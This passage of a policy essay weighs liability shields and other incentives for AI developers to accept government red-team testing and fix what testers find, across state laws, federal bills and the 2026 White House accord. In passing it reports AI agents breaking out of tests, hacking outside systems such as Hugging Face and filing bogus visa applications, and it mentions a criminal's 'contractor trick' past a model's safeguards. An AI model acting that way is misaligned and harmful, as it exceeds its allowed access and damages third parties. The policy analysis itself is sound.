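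Under the act, a company escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of several ways, including red-team testing, complaints from outsiders and, if the company follows NIST's risk framework or a similar one, an internal review. The act does not specify who must do the testing, so a finding from CAISI or UK AISI would presumably count.

The defence does not require a repair, but a separate provision does. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' written notice and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. A judge would probably be reluctant to excuse a company that found a violation and did not fix it, but the wording of the defence seems to allow it.

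A bigger weakness is that liability under the act depends on the developer's intent, which the developer usually knows without red-teaming. The hospital's developer did not intend its model to help criminals, so it has not broken the act. The act also protects a company when somebody else misuses its system. The Texas defence therefore mostly protects developers from penalties they were unlikely to face.

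Colorado wrote a stricter defence into its AI Act of 2024. The act required developers to take reasonable care that systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and medical treatment, did not discriminate. If the attorney general sued, a company had an affirmative defence if it could prove that it had discovered *and cured* the violation through red-teaming, user feedback or internal review, and that it had otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. The defence did not affect anyone else's right to sue.

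If a developer's red team had found that its hiring software marked down older applicants, and the developer had retrained the software, it would have had to show the attorney general how it found the problem, that the retraining worked, and that the rest of its risk management was in order. A shield for government findings would need nearly the same conditions. The act did not cover the hospital's case, because it concerned discrimination, not hacking.

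The legislature replaced the act before anyone could use the defence. It had postponed the act from February to June 2026, and xAI had sued to block it. In May 2026 lawmakers passed a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when automated systems help decide something important about them, and to offer explanations and human review. It drops the general duty of care, and with it the defence. A company that violates the new law still gets a chance to cure the violation, where a cure is possible, after the attorney general sends a notice. Companies now have less reason to look for violations before the state does, although they also have fewer duties.

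### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, went further than either state by proposing to block lawsuits by injured people. Her RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. The bill's findings mention healthcare, law and finance. If a doctor relied on a wrong dose from a model and the patient was harmed, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

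Lummis reasons that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools, so the law should make developers explain the tools and then hold the professionals responsible for using them. To earn the immunity, a developer would have to publish, before release, a *model card* describing the training data, tests, limitations and safeguards, and a *model specification* covering the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer would also have to keep both documents up to date and give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses.

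The duty to update resembles a rule about findings. A developer that "discovers a new and material failure mode" has 30 days to revise its documents. Suppose CAISI told a developer on 1 March that its model miscalculated doses for small children. The developer would have until 31 March to update, and would keep its immunity if a child was harmed on 20 March. If it had still published nothing when a child was harmed on 10 April, it would lose the immunity only if the missing update caused the harm, for instance because a warned doctor would have checked the dose.

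The developer would have to disclose the failure but not repair the model. That makes sense for dosing errors, because doctors can work around them, but publicly disclosing the contractor trick in the hospital case would tell criminals where to look. The bill allows redactions from the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it has no exception for an unrepaired security flaw. A developer could perhaps describe such a flaw in general terms, but it would have to guess how much detail a court would later require.

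The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, so a developer that ignored a serious finding might lose protection altogether. It also does not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. The criminal in the hospital case was not a professional serving a client, so the hospital could sue as it can now. For the claims the immunity does cover, the bill would override state law. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025 and will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

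### Illinois and the largest disasters

Illinois SB 3444, from 2026, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for the worst harms while leaving them liable for ordinary ones. It defined frontier models as those with a computing cost of more than $100 million. A *critical harm* meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or helped to cause. The harm had to occur either because someone used the model for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted with little human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would not have been liable for a critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

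The hospital's claim falls outside this on both counts, since a person directed the attack and the loss was $20 million. But suppose an AI agent acting without direction locked the records of 49 hospitals, costing each one $20 million, and a court counted the losses as property damage. The total would be $980 million, and every hospital could sue for negligence. If the agent attacked one more hospital, the total would reach $1 billion, and all 50 would have to prove recklessness instead.

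One argument for this shape is that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company little reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. But a developer worth tens of billions of dollars could pay for a $1 billion disaster, and that threat is worth keeping. A shield that covered only damages beyond what the company could pay would weaken the threat much less.

The Illinois bill also came closer than any other text to rewarding cooperation with federal testers. According to the legislature's summary, a developer would count as having met the publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety rules or signed an agreement with a federal agency that met certain terms. A testing agreement with CAISI might have qualified. The summary did not tie protection to what the agency found or what the developer did about it, so a developer could have left every reported flaw unfixed and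 kept the shield, as long as it was not reckless.

OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have become law, and its supporters now have to explain a threshold that at first seems to reduce a developer's liability when more people die.

### California and private certification

As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let an AI developer use a private body's certificate for its model as a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, if the certificate was valid when the harm occurred. The state attorney general would have approved the certifying bodies. Each would have written its own standards, tested developers' models against them, issued certificates and withdrawn them when a developer fell short.

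This applies to the hospital's lawsuit, unlike the Texas and Colorado defences. But a developer could hold both a certificate and a damning CAISI report, and the private body might never learn of the report unless it required developers to hand over government findings.

The certifiers would also compete for customers, so lenient ones would gain business until the attorney general noticed and withdrew their approval. Supporters answer that specialists can update their standards much faster than a legislature, and that a certifier whose clients keep causing accidents will lose its approval.

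SB 813 has not become law, but its central idea has spread to other states through Fathom's campaign and appeared in the House draft of June 2026. That draft relied on fines, whereas SB 813 offered a reward for passing.

### The federal turn in autumn 2026

The White House's national AI framework of 20 March 2026 recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) calls this "something like a liability shield". The framework also warned against open-ended liability, according to Holland & Knight's *White House Releases A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its recommendations have no legal force.

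Under that proposal, a state attorney general probably could not fine the hospital's developer over the criminal's attack. It is less clear whether the hospital could still recover its $20 million, because the recommendation concerned penalties and kept states' general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud. The developer would not have had to do anything in return for this protection. The same document, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), separately asks Congress to give national-security agencies enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, partly by consulting their developers, but it does not make either recommendation a condition of the other.

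The mood had changed by September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and researchers inside the companies were talking publicly about extinction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He argued that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Pringle's (2026) *If AI is going to destroy humanity* reports that he said on CNBC that companies whose own staff spoke of a 10% chance of disaster could not also ask the government to relieve them of liability.

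Bessent was partly responding to a request that nobody had made that week. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations between competitors, which would not have stopped the hospital from suing Anthropic. OpenAI had supported a limit on liability in Illinois, but that was months earlier. The confusion matters for anyone proposing a shield for government findings, because people in Washington now use "liability exemption" to mean several different things, and the administration rejected all of them in its most quotable statement.

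Existing law gives the government less power to hold companies responsible for their AI agents' hacks than Bessent's confidence suggests. On 2 October, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) described lawmakers and legal experts weighing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the FTC's powers and new legislation for this purpose, with no clear-cut answer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, generally requires intentional access without permission, so when an agent breaks out of a test, prosecutors have to show who intended the access.

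Two days later, President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. In a warning on 9 October, it told developers to disclose incidents and remedy the harm. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said of products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He was considering mandatory incident reports. His example was Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing between May and August. The government had told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Clayton wanted to require the behaviour that a shield would reward.

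### Whom the November recommendation covers

On 12 November the task force recommended leniency, but reports differed on who would get it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the aim as getting AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official had told Bloomberg that agencies should limit liability for such incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer, because the old standards for punishing companies might be outdated and might discourage them from sharing information. By that account, the administration had changed its position on AI developers within a month.

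Other accounts describe relief for the victims of attacks. In a summary of a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the task force wanted to limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. They would also protect operators of critical infrastructure from punitive action.

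The task force's words support this second reading. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller quotes it as referring to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That describes a bank or a hospital whose defences AI has overtaken. The administration's statement, as reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, also separates two subjects. One was how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The other was national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was working on with the companies.

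The relief was therefore almost certainly meant for companies that suffer attacks. A developer might qualify, like any other company, if criminals broke into its network, and a lawyer could argue that the phrase "voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities" covers more than that. But the phrase fits government findings poorly, because a developer can't voluntarily report a flaw that the government has just told it about.

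In the running example, the hospital could benefit, but the developer would get nothing. If the hospital reported the attack in good faith, federal health regulators might be lenient about its weak security. Each agency would have to agree to this, because the task force can only urge them. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) pointed out that the reported discussion did not amount to an adopted rule or a new legal protection.

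### OpenAI, Anthropic and the case for liability

OpenAI has gradually asked for less protection, or at least for protection it can defend more easily in public. In March 2025 it asked the White House for federal law to override state rules for companies that joined a voluntary testing partnership. A year later it supported SB 3444, arguing that the bill focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, and that states should move towards a consistent national standard. By June 2026 it had ruled out a blanket safe harbour in its blueprint for federal law.

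Anthropic's position on SB 3444 was that transparency rules should come with accountability, and that publishing a few documents should not excuse a developer from liability for a catastrophe. A shield that required developers to fix the flaw and kept some liability would be consistent with that position and with the company's earlier comments to NTIA, though Anthropic has not endorsed one.

Several members of Congress want to expand AI developers' liability instead. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a 291-page discussion draft on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House framework. It would put a duty of care on AI developers, let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue over defective designs and missing warnings, and end Section 230 protection for websites. It would also restrict state AI laws, so a company could gain uniform rules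 but lose much of its legal protection. House Democrats proposed a draft on 7 October that would also widen liability. An earlier bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. That would settle one of the questions now before the San Francisco court in plaintiffs' favour.

Hawley's other September 2025 bill, with Senator Richard Blumenthal, is the most direct opposite of a shield. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme, which could include red-teaming. It would fine developers that released a system without complying at least $1 million a day. Developers would get no legal protection for what the testers found.

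### Would a shield entrench the big companies?

Bessent, arguing for more American open-source models, told the same House hearing that large labs must not achieve "regulatory capture", meaning that they must not shape the rules to serve themselves. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC made a similar complaint about the antitrust exemption, comparing it to digging a moat.

The argument about liability shields rests on fixed costs. Suppose qualifying for a shield costs $5 million a year in lawyers, safety documents and staff to work with the testers. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue. If the start-up could not afford to qualify, customers and insurers would consider it riskier than its shielded rivals, even if its model were safer.

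Lawsuits have fixed costs too, and a $5 million legal defence is just as ruinous for the start-up. A shield with cheap conditions can therefore help small companies most. The RISE Act's conditions are cheap because they mostly consist of publishing documents, and they apply to developers of any size. SB 3444 covered only developers spending over $100 million on a model, so it would have protected the largest companies from liability for disasters but not smaller ones.

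A more awkward problem with a shield tied to government findings is that developers can't pay to qualify for it. CAISI's budget is small, so a start-up willing to fix every flaw might wait a year for a test. The August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so their developers might have no way to earn protection. Bessent hoped to see more of these companies.

A deadline for the testers, with approved outside testers as a fallback, would reduce this problem. Without a deadline, the capture objection seems right about this kind of shield, even if it is overstated for the RISE Act.

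### What each text would need

Colorado's abandoned defence would need the fewest changes to become such a shield. It required a company to discover a violation by testing, cure it and prove that it had done both. Drafters would have to make it cover dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities instead of discrimination, name the government testers, and add a retest, which Colorado never required. They would also have to decide whether to extend it to the hospital's claim, because as written it would only have spared the developer a state penalty.

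The Texas defence has the same limit and, unlike Colorado's, does not require the company to cure the violation. Its list of ways to discover a violation is useful because it protects a company whether its own staff or an outsider finds the violation.

SB 3444 already tied legal protection to an agreement with a federal agency, a link that Colorado lacked. To become such a shield, it would need a duty to repair flaws and a much lower harm threshold, since almost any useful finding from testers concerns harm well below $1 billion. SB 813 would need its certifiers to see government findings and to suspend a certificate while a serious one remained unresolved.

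The RISE Act is further from such a shield. The shield could reuse its 30-day deadline and its rule that a missed update must have caused the harm, but the act protects developers for disclosing flaws to professionals, whereas a hacking flaw should be kept secret at first and repaired soon after. The Latta amendment handled secrecy better. It would have kept companies' written notices out of public records and let the government use them only to seek a court order against the companies' conduct (House Rules Committee, 2026). A similar clause could cover red-teamers' findings without hiding them from an injured plaintiff.

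The November recommendation is the furthest from such a shield because it was written for the targets of the attack. The task force's full recommendations are due at the beginning of February 2027 and may include Michael's reporting standards for developers. Those standards could include leniency for developers that act on what they report, but only Congress could extend that leniency to the hospital's lawsuit in every state.

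## Do AI companies need a shield to take part?

The biggest American developers have not needed a shield so far. By May 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to let CAISI test their models, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, apparently without offering any company protection from lawsuits. That is the strongest fact against the proposal. A shield could still be worth having if it brought in developers that have not agreed to testing, or led these five to show the testers more and fix more of the flaws the testers find.

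### What the agreements offer

CAISI has not published its agreements, so one of them could contain a liability clause. But NIST's May announcement mentions no legal protection, and CAISI has little protection to offer because it cannot waive the hospital's claim. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record each side's intentions and create few duties that a court would enforce.

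NIST normally offers companies the terms in its standard contract for joint research, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), though CAISI may use different ones. Under the contract, NIST keeps a company's confidential information to itself unless the Freedom of Information Act, another law or a court requires its release. Either side can leave on 30 days' notice. The company must cover any loss to the government that arises from the company's use of NIST's research, or from selling products made with NIST's technical developments. If the hospital's developer had signed this contract and built its filter on the testers' advice, it might have to cover the government's losses from a lawsuit by the hospital over that advice.

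The five companies also signed when findings were becoming more useful to regulators. Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. OpenAI had asked the White House for liability protection that March, seven months after it first agreed to testing. It renewed its agreement in 2026, apparently without getting that protection, so it had never made it a condition of taking part.

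### What is missing

Meta was not among the five, though it agreed to the White House testing framework in August 2026. Developers of open-weight models are mostly outside the arrangements, but CAISI doesn't need their consent to test a model that anyone can download. It tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025 without an agreement. A shield wouldn't give testers more access to models that are already public, but it might give an American developer a reason to offer an open model for testing before publishing the weights.

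Some models also reach the public before the testers see them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave UK AISI access only afterwards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a public safety commitment made in 2024. The dispute was over whether Google had kept its commitment and did not involve lawsuits.

The depth of access also varies, since developers often remove safeguards for CAISI's tests, but apparently not always. NIST's announcement does not mention the companies' own red-team results, so CAISI may never learn about a flaw that a developer has already found. Nobody publishes a count of unfixed findings.

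No developer appears to have blamed any of these gaps on liability. This is weak evidence, because a company that limited testers' access on its lawyers' advice would probably not say so, and the advice would be privileged. The bargaining over the June 2026 executive order is better evidence, because legal exposure does not seem to have come up. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness. The reported lobbying to shorten the government's review period was about delay.

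In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that complying with federal rules should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. This goes further than the company's objection to the Illinois bill. A federal shield that defeated the hospital's claim would conflict with the proposal, even if the developer had to fix the flaw first.

The best evidence that companies do need a shield comes from a different programme. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities from many industries and decides which are most urgent. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, has sued for the programme's records. Its complaint alleges that whether companies share information with GOLD EAGLE depends on the liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information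 Sharing Act of 2015. It quotes a senior official who conceded at the launch that if Congress did not renew the act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

Officials evidently believe legal protection matters when they want companies to hand over information about vulnerabilities. But GOLD EAGLE needs reports from many companies that each have little to gain, whereas CAISI needs cooperation from a handful that get a free inspection in return.

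### Why they join anyway

Political pressure partly explains why companies take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed federal testing agreements in the last week of August 2024, as California's legislature was passing SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Sam Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement, saying it was "important that this happens at the national level" (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). Federal testing gave the companies an argument against state rules. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the day after reports that the administration was considering compulsory review.

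Anthropic had a particular reason to look cooperative. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk because it refused to loosen its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". Anthropic was in court with one part of the government while it renegotiated a testing agreement with another. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* cited this conflict as a reason to doubt how voluntary the cooperation is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly pointed out that the June order is voluntary in form but sets up classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Companies may expect these to remain after the voluntary stage ends.

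The government can also offer help that a developer cannot buy. A developer can hire good hackers, but not people who are free to use secret intelligence about weapons. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law lists classified intelligence, expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence, and secure computing among the capabilities that no private company can replicate. CAISI may be the only place where a company can find out whether its model would really help someone build a weapon.

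Developers may have more to fear from officials than from plaintiffs. The largest known penalty for a reported flaw is the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy, and the Commerce Department did not lift the last controls until 30 June. The order cut off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A liability shield would not have helped, because nobody was suing over the flaw.

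### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during testing. According to PYMNTS, some of the affected organisations never noticed.

The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems are fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on their findings.

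The companies promised to fix problems, which is close to what a shield would demand, without asking for legal protection in return. But nobody outside a company can check whether it keeps the promise. The accord carries no penalties, and the companies do not have to publish the audit results. It names no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so a company can choose an undemanding evaluator. The published descriptions give CAISI no role. The text says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

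The fourth layer increases the companies' legal risk, because punitive damages against a company in California depend on whether senior people took part in the misconduct or approved it. If an auditor had reported the contractor trick to the hospital developer's board and the directors had let the release go ahead, the hospital's lawyers would have evidence of that approval. State attorneys general could also compare a company's conduct with its public promise. Six companies accepted these risks without a shield, although lawyers for a less prominent developer might be more cautious.

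The government may soon stop leaving the checking to the companies. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on 12 October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and enforce it. A shield would weaken existing product-liability law, which, according to MeriTalk, Kupor also cited as one way to hold developers to account.

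### Compulsory testing and audits

A law could require developers to let testers or auditors in. The hospital would keep its claim, and a developer could not avoid testing by declining to take part. In the invented example above, compulsory testing without a shield reduced the total cost as much as the strictest shield did, and injured people bore half as much of that cost as they did under the shield.

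Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, published the most detailed American proposal on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. These companies would publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, much more than CAISI is known to get. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

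Private auditors would handle the compulsory part of the draft. CAISI would oversee the scheme and evaluate AI systems, but its guidelines would be voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The safety plans would only have to cover risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An auditor might therefore pass over a flaw that could cost one hospital $20 million, unless someone noticed that it could lock up fifty hospitals at once.

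The tradeoff in the draft is a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop frontier models. States could still apply their general laws, so the hospital's negligence claim would probably survive. The audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

OpenAI's blueprint, published two days earlier, comes closer to compulsory government red-teaming. It would require developers to let CAISI evaluate a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities, and to disclose publicly what CAISI found and how they responded. The hospital's lawyers would then have the findings without discovery. OpenAI asked for this while opposing "blanket safe harbors", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers fear written findings above all.

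The blueprint's weak point is CAISI's capacity. OpenAI would delay the requirement until CAISI had the staff and equipment for it. Developers could go ahead whenever CAISI ran late, so, as Khan observed, the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. More money would help, and the House draft would authorise $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's present budget.

Anthropic wants a stronger rule, under which developers would have to engage an independent evaluator and the government could block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Developers would also have to test their own security regularly and tell an agency which kinds of flaw they had found and whether they had fixed them. This reporting duty deals directly with unfixed flaws, which a shield can't do at a company that doesn't want its protection. But in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says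 government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Mandatory testing has other drawbacks. The Decoder noted that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Mandatory reviews could also weaken cooperation. A developer can be forced to hand over a model, but it would be hard to require by law the kind of weekly meetings in which OpenAI's engineers helped UK AISI attack one layer of protection at a time. Compulsory tests also give more power to whoever controls the testers, which matters more now that CAISI's staff are moving closer to the White House.

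### A condition of federal contracts

The government could instead refuse to buy from developers that won't accept testing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose reaching that point in stages. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. From the third year, testing could become mandatory for frontier developers whose federal contracts exceed a set value, and for those the government designates as critical infrastructure. OpenAI's blueprint similarly suggests banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation.

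Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with sabotage, such as a foreign spy planting hidden behaviour in a model during training. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into a developer's systems, and private specialists would try to corrupt its models. These tests would not have caught the contractor trick, but the same purchasing power could support tests that would catch it.

Unlike a shield, a contract condition doesn't limit the hospital's claims against the developer, and agencies could introduce much of it without Congress. But it works only on companies that want the government's business. Trump and the Defense Secretary have outlined a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government, and a developer already being phased out loses little by refusing a test. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also shows how officials might use such leverage to seek concessions unrelated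 to safety.

Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share only anonymised lessons with other companies, to avoid giving attackers a guide. That is sensible, but classification could accidentally shield developers. The government can ask courts to keep secret documents out of a lawsuit, so the hospital might lose its best evidence even if the developer had fixed nothing.

### Insurance that rewards testing

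An insurer could charge less to developers that accept testing and make repairs. Suppose it charges $2 million a year for $50 million of cover, or $1.4 million if government testers have attacked the model and its repairs have passed a retest. The developer that qualifies saves $600,000 a year, and if a criminal gets past the safeguards anyway, the insurer pays the hospital's $20 million claim, whereas the hospital would get nothing under a shield that barred the claim.

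Insurers have inspected other dangerous machines. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent its own inspectors to examine the boilers it covered. Boilers exploded often enough for Hartford to learn which faults mattered, but AI insurers have few claims to learn from. In late 2025, some large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

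A discount of $600,000 is also small compared with the cost of delaying a major release, so it would influence a start-up much more than OpenAI. Discounts would need to reward testing itself as well as good results, because a developer that expects a bad finding to raise its premium has another reason to avoid testing. No insurer will cover the worst catastrophes in full, so testing for those risks needs other support.

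### Stronger confidentiality

The mildest alternative to a shield is to promise developers that findings will stay private. Patients and hospitals would lose little, because a plaintiff could still demand the report in discovery. The law already provides much of this privacy. For some joint research with companies, agencies can withhold commercially valuable data from the public for up to five years, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*.

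Developers lack protection from other parts of the government. Other agencies regularly give CAISI feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. A rule that kept findings away from export-control officials might reassure a company that remembers June 2026, much as NASA's role reassured pilots. But it could also stop the government from acting on a finding that really was an emergency. An exception for imminent danger would help, although the government and Anthropic disagreed about that question.

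Secrecy also hinders safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI released all this without a shield, while facing lawsuits on other matters. Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government, which will not disclose its testing framework, so outside researchers cannot know whether officials test for the same kind of failure.

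### The reply in favour of a shield

Supporters of a shield can answer that the present arrangement is fragile. If CAISI's agreements resemble NIST's standard contract, a developer could leave with a month's notice. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its partners joined partly because of political pressure that may not last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a plan for the Commerce Department to collect developers' red-team results, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Developers might also reconsider taking part if a jury awarded punitive damages based on a CAISI report.

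A shield might also get government testers deeper access. To qualify, a developer could have to give them the model without safeguards, its own red-team results and enough time for a retest. The 40 evaluations are consistent with this argument, since they show that companies will take part but give little evidence of how much they hold back. However, nobody has shown that companies hold back because they fear liability. If the real reason is the cost of delay or the protection of trade secrets, a shield would give up part of the hospital's rights for little extra access.

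Supporters are right that Congress has not made testing compulsory. Obernolte and Trahan's draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Congress was still considering in late October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before adjourning (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

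But a shield that covered the hospital's claim in every state would also need an act of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly support compulsory testing, whereas Bessent has said the government should not exempt the labs from liability. If Congress stays deadlocked, agencies can still set contract conditions, tighten confidentiality and promise not to seek their own penalties from developers that fix flaws.
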